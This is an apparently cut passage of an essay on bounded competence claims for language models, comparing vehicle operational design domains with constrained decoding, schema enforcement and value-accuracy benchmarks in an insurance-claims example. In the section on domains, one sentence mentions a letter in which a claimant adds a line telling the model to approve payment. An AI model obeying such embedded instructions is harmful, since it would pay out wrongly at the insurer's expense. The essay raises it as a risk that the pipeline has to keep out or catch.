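# Fixed schemas, constrained outputs and bounded competence claims for language models

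## Competence claims for vehicles and for language models

A competence claim states that a system performs a named task to a stated level under stated conditions, and behaves safely outside those conditions. In California, the maker of a self-driving car must produce one before the state allows the car to operate as a commercial service on public roads. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, accept any text and reply with text. Their makers publish test scores and usage rules, but no competence claim.

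Businesses still use these models for narrow jobs, such as sorting complaints into categories or copying dates and sums from letters into a database. For these jobs they tightly constrain the model's output, for example to a fixed list of answers or a form with typed fields. A model that can only reply with one of six labels looks much easier to vouch for than a chatbot. Whether anyone can actually vouch for it depends on what a competence claim requires. The vehicle industry offers the clearest example, because its companies and regulators have had to write down the parts of such a claim.

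### The operational design domain

A vehicle's competence claim centers on its operational design domain (ODD), the written set of conditions under which the system should work properly. The standard definition comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits, follows it closely. The definition in its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the surroundings, the time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

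Waymo runs driverless taxis in a number of American cities. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) defines a very broad ODD in two pages and a map. The ODD includes freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at every speed limit and hour of the day, and in all rain and fog. It excludes roads with widespread snow or ice and everywhere outside the boundary on the map.

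Such a list makes a car safer only if the car can tell when it has left the listed conditions. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) show how engineers can define those conditions in measurable terms, using a self-parking car as an example. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and work back to the conditions that make it more likely. They then give each condition a unit and numerical bands. Rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour, and fog is in the worst of five bands when visibility is below 60 metres. While the car is moving, sensors supply the current values and software compares them with the limits.

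The limits can come from experiments. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, on simulated runs, including some where the car failed to stay safe. For a certain range of fog and sun angle, one of the resulting rules puts the car inside its domain when the vehicle lighting measures up to 60.48 lux and outside it above that. Without the simulations, few engineers would have guessed that more light could take a car out of its domain.

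The car also needs a fallback at the edge of its ODD, because detecting snow is not enough if the car keeps driving. California's current rules, which Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* dates to 28 April 2026, cover both the limits and the fallback. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the maker names the ODD and certifies that the car's design prevents it from driving itself outside it. The maker also lists the conditions the car cannot handle reliably, explains how the system recognises bad weather, and describes how the car reacts once it is outside its ODD. The usual reaction is to reach a minimal risk condition, which the California DMV defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

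### Waymo's number and its limit

Waymo also quantifies its claim. The company reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred the same cars from California's freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says neither incident led to an injury or a collision. It then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reports the recall that followed. Potter, in *Waymo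 Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, traces the problem to a first pause in May and to a federal recall report in June, in which Waymo described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. Waymo made corrections and resumed freeway rides, but its cars drove into work zones again.

The 82% figure is compatible with the ban because it pools all the miles the cars drove, and a good average can include poor performance on one kind of road. Waymo's August list did not separate construction zones from the rest of the freeway, so on paper the cars were inside their domain when they failed. One could also argue that Waymo had defined the domain too broadly. Either way, the DMV could restrict a specific part of it. The DMV removed freeways from the domain until Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other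 hazards, while service on surface streets, more than half a million rides a week, continued.

The difference in crash rates also varies by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a much smaller gap between Waymo and human drivers in San Francisco, where Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower, than in Los Angeles (71%) or Phoenix (76%). The difference also depends on the version of the system. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned to Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from earlier miles may not apply to its current cars.

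### Tokens, prompts and the missing domain

A language model's input text is called its prompt, and it usually combines the operator's instructions with the material the model has to work on. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, digits or punctuation marks, and gives each one a number. The model uses the whole sequence to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again. The reply grows one token at a time until the model produces a special stop token.

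This procedure is the same for a sonnet, a tax question and a claims letter. Makers of general-purpose models train them to be useful for all of these, so there is no list of operating conditions and no equivalent of a vehicle's rain gauge to detect when a prompt falls outside them. Models sometimes decline a request or admit ignorance, but somebody would have to test that behaviour too, and a prompt far outside anything the maker tried may get a reply as fluent as any other.

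Operators try to restrict a model to one domain, typically by writing in the prompt that it should answer only insurance questions, for example. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues point out that the model takes every part of the prompt into account, so any fragment of text can outweigh earlier instructions. They tried to restrict two small models, the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, to science and engineering questions. Instructions in the prompt proved fragile and often made the models worse at the questions they were supposed to answer. Simple classifiers that used the models' internal activations did much better, and at the best layers they distinguished questions inside the domain from those outside it more than 90% of the time.

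I would not put much weight on the first of these results today.

The two models started at only 33% and 48% on the science questions, and current models follow instructions far better. The classifiers are more interesting because they work like the parking car's sensors, checking from outside the conversation whether an input belongs to the domain. But somebody still has to define the domain, and nobody has done that for a general-purpose model.

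### Khlaaf's argument for assessing applications

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that nobody can assess the risk of a general model without an operating envelope.

Her argument starts from the engineering definition of a safe system as one that does not harm people, property or the environment. A system can meet its specification perfectly and still hurt someone, so the assessor looks for hazards, meaning conditions that can lead to harm, and rates each by its probability and severity. For hardware, the assessor can estimate the probability by counting how often parts break. Software fails systematically rather than wearing out at random, so the same cause produces the same failure until someone changes the design. Machine learning is harder still to assess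 because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so an assessor cannot infer the model's behaviour from its design.

The remaining step is to examine the system in the situations where people will use it. Khlaaf writes that this is "intractable" for a general model because of "the sheer number of applications and, therefore, risks posed". She proposes specifying the application first and assessing the risks of each intended use separately. Aviation already works this way. Authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements, and no procedure exists for certifying a generic vehicle for every domain. In her view, presuming that evaluators must first work out how to test general models on every conceivable task is contrary to established safety practice.

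To describe an application, Khlaaf adapts the ODD from cars and gives it five categories:

- the application or domain, such as health, law or finance
- the users and agents, including the people whose data the system processes and any human who checks its output
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm can enter or spread, from training data to the user interface
- protected characteristics, such as race, disability or language
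- assets, such as data, computing equipment and money

The assessor goes through all five for each hazard. In Khlaaf's worked example, the developers of a skin-cancer classifier have under-represented some groups in the training data, and someone uses the classifier on non-white skin. The domain is health, the person at risk is the end user, the vector is the training data, the characteristic is race, and the likely effect is a missed or wrong diagnosis. Khlaaf scores the hazard 2B, which stands for critical severity (the second of four levels) and a probable frequency (the second of five). The developers then add mitigations and score again, until no undesirable risk is left.

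The argument is convincing against blanket claims that a general model is safe. It is less useful for hazards that come with the model in any application, such as help with a cyberattack, because the attacker chooses the application. That hardly matters to a business that wants a model for one job. A more serious gap is that naming an application does not define its limits. An insurer can declare that its model handles household claims and still receive any kind of document in the post. Khlaaf's categories cover whom and what to consider, but they include no measurable limit like 0.77 centimetres of rain an hour, and she leaves estimating probabilities outside her paper's scope.

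### Four kinds of structure

Suppose this insurer uses a model to turn each claimant's letter into a record with four fields: claim type, date of the loss, amount, and next action. In a letter that arrives on Monday 16 March, a claimant writes that a pipe burst the weekend before last and ruined the kitchen floor, that the plumber charged $480, and that the flooring firm has not sent its quote yet.

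The insurer can tighten this pipeline in four ways. It can use fixed labels (an enum, in programming terms), so that the claim type must be water, fire, theft, storm, liability or other. It can write an extraction schema, a machine-readable description of the output's required fields, types and permitted values, so that the date is always a calendar date and the amount is always a number. It can enumerate the actions, so that the record can lead only to a request for documents, referral to a human adjuster, or payment. And it can close the input by replacing the letter with an online form that has only menus and number boxes, so that the claimant cannot enter free text.

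Labels, schemas and action lists restrict a model's output, and a closed form restricts its input. Unlike an instruction in the prompt, these restrictions do not have to depend on the model following them. Software can enforce a schema through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema as the model generates text, and ordinary code determines which actions are available. Structure is therefore useful to anyone who wants to make a competence claim, because part of the claim's boundary is set in code that an engineer can inspect.

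### The argument for structure

Put as premises, the case that the insurer's pipeline can carry a competence claim goes like this:

1. Every output has the promised form.
2. The values in it are true, as often as the claim promises.
3. Fields that the letter does not answer stay blank.
4. Each label has a definition.
5. The classifier is stable: it gives the same letter the same label when only the arrangement of the prompt changes.
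6. The letters that arrive in use stay inside the domain.
7. A wrong answer can do only limited harm.
8. The insurer knows the error rate.

If all eight conditions hold, the insurer can state what the pipeline does, how well, on which letters, and what happens otherwise. None of the conditions can be dropped entirely, but they trade off against each other to some extent. For example, a pipeline that can only request documents can be allowed more errors than one that pays claims.

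The record's format has to be right first because other software reads it. If the amount field contains "about five hundred, plus the floor", the payment system either stops or stores something nobody intended, and the field has no value to mark right or wrong.

A record can fit the schema and still be false. If the correct amount is $480, an entry of $4,800 also satisfies the schema, but the insurer's task is to record what happened to the claimant. The premise about truth requires the level of accuracy that the claim states, which can be less than perfect, since Waymo's cars crash too.

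The letter about the pipe shows why blank fields need a separate premise. "The weekend before last" could mean 7 or 8 March, and the full amount isn't known yet because the flooring firm hasn't sent its quote. A schema that requires one date and one number forces the model to supply them anyway. Leaving a field blank is the pipeline's equivalent of a vehicle pulling over. It lets the insurer see that the letter doesn't contain the answer and that a person should look at it.

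A label can only be judged wrong against a definition. If a pipe bursts in a storm, for example, the insurer needs a rule for whether the claim type is water or storm. Without one, its own adjusters will disagree, and an error rate for that field will reflect little more than whose opinion the testers used.

Test results are a reliable guide to later use only if the model's labels stay the same under minor changes to the prompt. Suppose that listing "storm" before "water" is enough to change the label on this letter. The insurer's test result would then depend on the order of the list as much as on the model's understanding of letters, and a colleague who tidied the prompt would invalidate the result without noticing.

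The domain premise raises the same problem for language models as San Francisco and Phoenix do for vehicles. An error rate measured on ordinary household letters is weak evidence of how the model will handle a claim for a damaged cargo ship, or a letter in which the claimant has added a line telling the model to approve payment. The pipeline must either keep such letters out or detect them and hand them over.

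Some wrong records will look exactly like right ones, so no check will catch them and no fallback will start. The damage then depends entirely on what actions the records can trigger. An unnecessary request for documents wastes postage and some goodwill, but a payment to the wrong person may be impossible to recover.

Finally, "to a stated level" requires a number, which the insurer can get only by comparing records with correct answers on letters like the ones it will receive. Reimer's warning about old miles applies here too, because the number holds only for a frozen configuration, meaning one model version, prompt, schema and set of decoding settings that stay fixed from test to use. An insurer that switches to a newer model has to repeat the comparison.

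## How constrained decoding guarantees the form of an output

The insurer's first condition was that every record has the promised form. Constrained decoding can meet this condition without improving the model, because it changes only how software picks each token. A separate program, usually called the engine, blocks any token that would break that form.

### The mask

Developers usually write the schema in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing data in JSON, a text format made of named fields. The engine compiles the schema into a form it can check token by token, such as a finite automaton or a context-free grammar. A finite automaton is a set of states with the permitted characters leading from one to the next. A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that can describe nested data, such as lists inside lists. OpenAI uses a grammar, according to its announcement, as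 quoted in the forum post *Structured Outputs Deep-dive*.

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the loop that then runs for every token:

1. The engine updates its position in the automaton or grammar to match the text so far.
2. It marks every token in the vocabulary after which the text could still become a valid record. These marks are the mask.
3. The model computes its probabilities as usual.
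4. The software sets the probability of every unmarked token to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. It picks a token from those that remain and adds it to the output, or ends the output if the pick is the stop token.

Suppose the model is filling in the insurer's record and has reached the claim type. It gives "burst" a probability of 0.5, "water" 0.3, "storm" 0.1 and "pipe" 0.1. No label on the list begins with "burst" or "pipe", so the decoder sets both to zero. It then divides the other two by their sum, 0.4, which gives "water" 0.75 and "storm" 0.25.

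Often the mask allows only one token, such as the quotation mark after a finished label. Guidance, an open-source engine, adds such tokens without running the model. On a set of function-call schemas, Geng and colleagues measured 6.4 milliseconds per token with Guidance and 15.4 with no constraint, so masking need not slow generation.

If the schema allows any record at all, at least one valid record is possible when decoding starts. At each step, the mask allows only tokens that keep some valid record possible, and it allows the stop token only when the text is already a complete valid record. Any output that ends with the stop token therefore fits the schema. This holds regardless of the model's quality, so the insurer doesn't need test letters to establish it.

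The guarantee depends on an exact mask, which is tricky to compute because the model's tokens do not line up with the units of the grammar. A single token can contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the beginning of the next field. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) explain in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that an engine can guarantee valid output only if it works out how the tokens align with the grammar's units, which is hard to do quickly.

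### What voids the guarantee

The proof covers only outputs that reach the stop token. Every request has a maximum length, and a record that reaches it before finishing is cut off. The mask cannot prevent this, because a free-text field with no length limit can continue indefinitely without violating the schema.

The model may also refuse. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a refusal value outside the schema that a developer's code can detect. In the same announcement, OpenAI promises JSON that matches the schema only if the response contains no refusal and does not stop early.

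OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, opens with a broader promise that the model will "always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema", and says that developers don't need to validate the format. It later lists exceptions for refusals and length limits, and notes that some features of JSON Schema are unavailable. The insurer's code therefore has to check how each response ended before it reads the record.

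When an engine doesn't support a feature in a schema, rejecting the schema does little harm, because the developer finds out before the model generates any output. Accepting the schema and ignoring the unsupported rule is worse. Geng and colleagues call an engine that does this under-constrained, and an engine that blocks valid data over-constrained.

To see how often engines fail, one study tested six of them, including OpenAI's and Google's Gemini, on 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software projects. For each schema, it recorded whether the engine accepted the schema and whether the output then passed an independent validator. The table shows the results for GitHub schemas with 10 to 30 fields (easy) and 100 to 500 fields (hard), as shares of all schemas in each group.

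| Engine | Easy: accepted | Easy: valid output | Hard: accepted | Hard: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No engine, prompt only | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 8% | 7% | under 1% | not reported |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the open-source engines ran on a model with 1 billion parameters and the commercial ones ran on their own models. Anything that took longer than 40 seconds to compile or generate counted as a failure, and the figures date from January 2025. Still, they show two different policies. OpenAI rejected most schemas but returned valid output for nearly all it accepted, while the open-source engines accepted far more and failed more often afterwards. On the official JSON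 Schema test suite, XGrammar accepted invalid data in 38 of the 45 categories and Guidance in one.

A customer of a commercial model usually cannot replace the provider's decoding engine with a better one. Masking needs the probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step, and services such as OpenAI's did not expose them, according to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023). Providers' engines also differ in which formats they can enforce. In the tests in *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), OpenAI's could enforce JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, but the one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 could enforce only JSON.

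These problems should matter little to the insurer. Its record has four fields, and Geng and colleagues excluded GitHub schemas with fewer than ten fields from their experiments because those schemas were too easy. The insurer can also run an ordinary validator on every finished output to catch truncated records, refusals and ignored rules, and send the failures to a person.

### How masking changes the odds

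The guarantee does not determine which valid record the model produces. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) found many wrong values in records that were almost always valid. Most such errors are unrelated to masking invalid tokens, but masking can cause others.

Write *p*(*v* | *s*) for the probability that the model gives to token *v* after the text *s*. Masked decoding samples from

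$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{p(v \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}[v \text{ is allowed after } s]}{Z(s)}$$

where the indicator **1** equals one for allowed tokens and zero for the rest, and *Z*(*s*) is the total probability of the allowed tokens. One might expect this to give the model's own distribution with the invalid outputs removed. But that distribution, the model's true distribution conditional on validity, has a different formula, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives from Bayes' rule:

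$$p(v \mid s, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid s)\,\frac{h(sv)}{h(s)}$$

Here *h*(*s*) is the probability that the model, continuing freely from *s*, would produce a valid output, and *sv* is *s* followed by *v*. Masking in effect sets *h* to 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely the model is to reach it.

The difference can be large. Suppose the insurer's schema allows only two claim types, "water_leak" and "storm". For one letter, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "water" and 0.1 to "storm" as the first token. After "water", it assigns 0.99 to "_flood", which would form a label the schema doesn't allow, and 0.01 to "_leak". It ends the label with probability 0.9 after "storm" and always ends it after "_leak". Without the constraint, the model would write "water_leak" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "storm" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The valid labels have a total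 probability of 0.099, and dividing each label's probability by this total gives the conditional distribution.

| Label | No mask | Masked decoding | Conditional on validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| water_leak | 0.9% | 90% | 9.1% |
| storm | 9% | 10% | 90.9% |
| anything else | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |

Masking returns "water_leak" 90% of the time, even though the model assigns "storm" ten times the probability of "water_leak" as a complete label. The software chooses "water" before the mask blocks "_flood", which leaves only "_leak". Always choosing the most likely token does not help, because it selects "water" first and so returns "water_leak" every time.

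Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the effect in Mixtral, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). They prompted it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit binary strings that start with 1. The first digit was 0 or 1 about equally often, and after a 0 the grammar forced four more zeros. Only 30% of the outputs now ended in 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates the distortion for the same grammar and a model that assigns every string the same probability. Each of the 17 valid strings should come up 1 time in 17, but masking returns 00000 half the time.

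The conditional distribution is faithful to the model but not necessarily closer to the truth. In the insurance example, the model gave 89% of its probability to "water_flood". If the letter describes a flood, both permitted labels may be wrong, and calling it a storm could be as bad as calling it a leak. The insurer should then correct the list, for instance by adding a flood label or an escape value that lets the model decline.

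For a short list of labels, software can easily remove the distortion by computing the probability of each complete label and dividing each by their total, without generating any text. A whole record has far too many possible values for this method.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues use the term grammar-aligned decoding for the general task of sampling valid outputs in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. This is difficult because computing *h* exactly would mean adding up the model's probabilities over every possible continuation. An alternative is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs, but this would reject nine attempts in ten in the example above, and might never succeed with a long output and a strict grammar.

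ASAp learns *h* from its own samples. It starts as ordinary masking, with *h* set to 1 wherever a valid ending exists. After each sample, it works backwards through the text and lowers its estimates by the probability that the mask removed. In the insurance example, one draw of "water_leak" lowers the estimate after "water" from 1 to 0.01. On the next draw, the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 for "water" and 0.1 × 1 for "storm", which gives "water" a chance of about 8%. Once "storm" has also come up, both estimates are exact and the chance settles at 9.1%.

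ASAp needs only two samples for two labels, but real grammars are much larger. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp has to discover each invalid continuation before it can discount it, and the number of invalid continuations can grow exponentially with the length of the output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem and still saw little convergence on some problems. On one programming problem, ASAp produced the right program 1,588 times, against 12 for plain masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced the right program 69 times, against 363 for plain masking, because plain masking happened to favour the most likely answer.

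An insurer that wants one record per letter, and will not pay to generate 2,000, could instead train the model with the mask applied, as *GrammarRL* (2026) proposes. On two of the paper's tasks, a trained 1-billion-parameter model scored higher in a single pass than sampling methods that generated ten times as much text. But the insurer would then have to test the new model.

### The dispute over format and reasoning

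Besides distorting the odds, a rigid format might make answers worse by interfering with the reasoning behind them. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that it does, and that stricter formats generally do more damage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in free text and 49% when the prompt asked for JSON with a particular schema. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23%.

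A mask did not cause the fall in either case, since the schema was specified only in the prompt. Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers on these problems also failed to parse 60% of the time. These failures, which a mask would prevent, probably explain much of its drop. Tam and colleagues did test OpenAI's JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of several names, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response in this mode put the answer field before the reasoning field. A model generates text from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it.

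The newer GPT-4o-mini lost little accuracy when Tam and colleagues enforced a schema. It scored 92% on GSM8K with the schema, against 95% in free text, and did slightly better with the schema on the letter puzzle. On classification tasks, unlike reasoning tasks, JSON mode often matched free text, and it clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 possible diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that a narrower set of answers leaves less room for mistakes.

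Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick separated the effect of the prompt from that of the mask by running six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems, with and without a mask, while keeping the prompt the same. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it with the prompt alone. D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, who had helped identify the distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, now attribute only a small part of the accuracy loss to it.

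A theorem supports this reading. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, compare masked and unmasked generation with the same prompt, the same expected format and the same preceding reasoning. If the correct answer *y* satisfies the constraint, then

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge p(y)$$

where each *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step on the way to *y*. No *Z* exceeds one, so masking never lowers the chance of the correct answer.

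The theorem is compatible with the distortion in the insurance example. If "storm" is correct there, masking raises its chance from 9% to 10%, as the theorem requires. But its chance under the model's conditional distribution is 91%, and masking gave nearly all the freed probability to "water_leak". The theorem also counts an answer as wrong if software cannot extract it in the required format, so it does not cover correct answers in prose that a human could read.

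In experiments on ten models with up to 27 billion parameters, Nguyen and colleagues found that masking matched or beat unmasked generation under equal conditions. The largest and most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from masks that also ruled out impossible answers. For example, in the letter puzzle with four names, the mask allowed only answers of exactly four letters. Part of the improvement therefore comes from information about the answer that the researchers built into the mask.

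Less favourable results usually come from comparing JSON with free text, which changes more than the mask. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested eleven models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on questions about a passage fell from 81% to 74% when it had to answer in JSON. They marked any reply that contained the correct phrase as correct, which favours longer prose answers. Multiple-choice results mostly changed by only a few points, though Phi-3 dropped from 67% to 55% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

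Stronger models seem to lose less. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss from requesting a format in three recent commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. But in *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with JSON on the hardest level of a competition mathematics set, while the stronger Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Fan's prompt required a long record with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of every step, and Haiku often ran out of tokens before finishing it. Quadrupling the token limit did not remove the loss for GPT-4o-mini, so length was not the only problem. Fan concludes that a format hurts performance when the task is already close to the limit of what the model can do.

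Classifying a letter about a burst pipe is very different from solving competition mathematics problems, so the insurer can expect little harm from the format itself. It should still avoid forcing the model to reply only with the arguments of a function call, a common setting that an insurer could easily switch on without noticing if it implements its list of actions as function calls. When Fan used this setting with GPT-4o-mini, the model wrote no reasoning, and its score fell to 10% from 60% in free text.

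### Reasoning first

The usual remedy is to let the model reason in free text and constrain only the answer. A developer can put a reasoning field before the answer field, or make a second call to turn the first reply into JSON. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a single call, in which the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token and the engine then starts masking. The paper reports gains of up to 27% over ordinary free text. In Fan's tests, reasoning before formatting recovered 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku 4.5 and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

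*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) masks only the text after the marker that closes the model's reasoning. If the model uses up its token limit while still reasoning, the answer is empty, so the form is guaranteed only if the reasoning ends before the limit.

Reasoning first also changes what decides the label. If *r* stands for a possible piece of reasoning, the probability of a label is

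$$\Pr(\text{label}) = \sum_{r} p(r)\,q(\text{label} \mid r)$$

The mask acts only on *q*, the last step, so it has no influence on the reasoning that comes before. If that reasoning concludes that a storm broke the pipe, the model will almost certainly output "storm". The set of possible labels is still closed, but the choice among them now depends on open-ended text that may be hundreds of words long and differ from run to run. An engineer can inspect the labels in advance but not the reasoning, so the insurer can only measure how often the reasoning leads to the right label.

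Even if the reasoning correctly identifies a flood and includes the fact that the list has no label for one, the mask will still force a choice between "water_leak" and "storm", and the payment system will receive only the label. Storing the reasoning with the record would at least let an adjuster find out later what happened.

### Enforcing rules of meaning

A mask can enforce more than format if someone writes the rules down. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) uses an Answer Set Grammar, a context-free grammar with logical conditions attached to its rules. In the paper's example, a context-free grammar can require a string to have all its a's first, then its b's, then its c's, but it cannot require equal numbers of each. The added conditions count each group and reject any string in which the counts differ.

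During generation, a logic solver checks each candidate token and allows it only if some continuation could still satisfy every condition. One test is Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which an agent rearranges coloured blocks. A grammar ensures that the output is a list of well-formed commands. A further condition lets the agent pick up a block only when its hand is empty, and checking this requires background facts about the position of every block.

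Obeying all the rules is not enough to solve a puzzle, since an agent could pick up and put down the same block forever. Albinhassan and colleagues therefore distinguish validity (obeying the rules) from correctness (solving the task), and add a search that tries many valid continuations and scores them with a task-specific reward. With this search, models of about 1 billion parameters outperformed much larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, on tasks such as planning and combinatorial puzzles. These tasks have exact rules, and a program can check whether an answer solves them.

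Someone must first formalise the grammar of the output, the conditions that connect its parts, the facts of the case, and the reward that guides the search. Albinhassan and colleagues acknowledge that this requires knowledge of the subject and skill in logic programming, although language models can now draft some of the code. Checking the conditions can also take exponential time in the worst case.

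The insurer could formalise a few useful rules, such as that the date of the loss cannot be later than 16 March, when the letter arrived, and that the next action cannot be payment while the amount is blank. These rules would block some false records, but they would accept either 7 March or 8 March as the date the pipe burst. To require that the date agree with the letter, the insurer would need a formal statement of what the letter means, and it uses the model to work that out.

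## Wrong values in valid records

The insurer's second condition was that the values in its records be true as often as claimed. A validator can check a record's form without seeing the letter it came from. To check the values, someone must first read the letter and write down the correct answers. That work may be why earlier tests of constrained decoding reported only schema validity, according to *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026). Tests that check values find many wrong ones in correctly formed records.

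### Field accuracy and record accuracy

Value accuracy is the share of fields whose content matches the correct answer. A high value accuracy can hide how few records are right from top to bottom. Suppose a record has *n* fields, each correct with probability *p*, and errors in different fields are independent. Then

$$\Pr(\text{whole record correct}) = p^n$$

If a record has 20 fields, each right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that the whole record is right is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so nearly one record in five contains a mistake. At the same accuracy per field, 96% of the insurer's four-field records would be fully right. One of the benchmarks below uses a form with 369 fields, and only about 2.5% of those records would be fully right. For 99% of 20-field records to be fully right, each field would need to be right 99.95% of the time.

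Real errors are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands a letter may get several fields wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer records. If each of 20 fields is correct 99% of the time, the share of fully correct records could be as low as 80%, if no record has more than one error, or as high as 99%, if all 20 fields are always wrong together. The insurer therefore can't calculate field accuracy and record accuracy from each other and has to measure both.

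Which percentage matters depends on the use. An analyst who wants the average cost of a burst pipe can tolerate scattered errors, but an automatic payment needs the claim type, amount and action to be right in the same record. Anyone making a competence claim has to state which of the two percentages they are promising.

### The Structured Output Benchmark

Singh and colleagues measured both in April 2026. They gave 21 models a passage, a question and a schema, and compared each reply with a reference record that a person had written or edited. The 5,000 text records use Wikipedia paragraphs, and the questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Another 209 records come from page images and 115 from recorded meetings. The models received transcripts of these, so difficulty processing images or audio cannot explain their mistakes.

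| Source | Average length | Best value accuracy | Best share of fully correct records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 919 tokens | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Page transcripts | 527 tokens | 67.2% | 13.0% |
| Meeting transcripts | 7,373 tokens | 23.7% | under 1% |

On the Wikipedia text, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned a valid record 99.97% of the time. It got 82.5% of the values right, but only 48.6% of its records had every value correct. In one meeting record, a model returned "25 to 35" as the target age for a product instead of the correct "15 to 35 years", an error no validator would detect.

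The model with the best value accuracy was different for each source, and GPT-5.4 fell from third place on Wikipedia text to ninth on page transcripts. So an insurer that receives scanned letters should not choose its model based on a test on clean text.

These scores somewhat understate the models' accuracy. Singh and colleagues required an exact match, so "United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American", and "First of December" as wrong for "December 1st". Correct items in a different order also lost marks. One of the published schemas requires a free-text "reasoning" field, which a model could fill correctly in many ways. A softer score, which gives partial credit for shared words, raises the best result to 88.7% on Wikipedia text and 46.4% on meetings, so a large part of the shortfall remains even without strict matching.

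Singh and colleagues also turned reasoning off, or to its lowest setting where they could not turn it off, so the results may understate what the same models can do with more reasoning. The authors work for JigsawStack, and their own extraction model, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth overall. Their spot checks suggested an error rate of about 3% in the answer key for the text records, which is too high to support a claim of 99% accuracy. They corrected the errors they found.

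The insurer's schema makes the accuracy part of the claim easier to test, though it does not make the values true. A label from a fixed list, a calendar date and a plain number each have only one correct written form, so exact matching is fair for all of them.

### What enforcement does to the values

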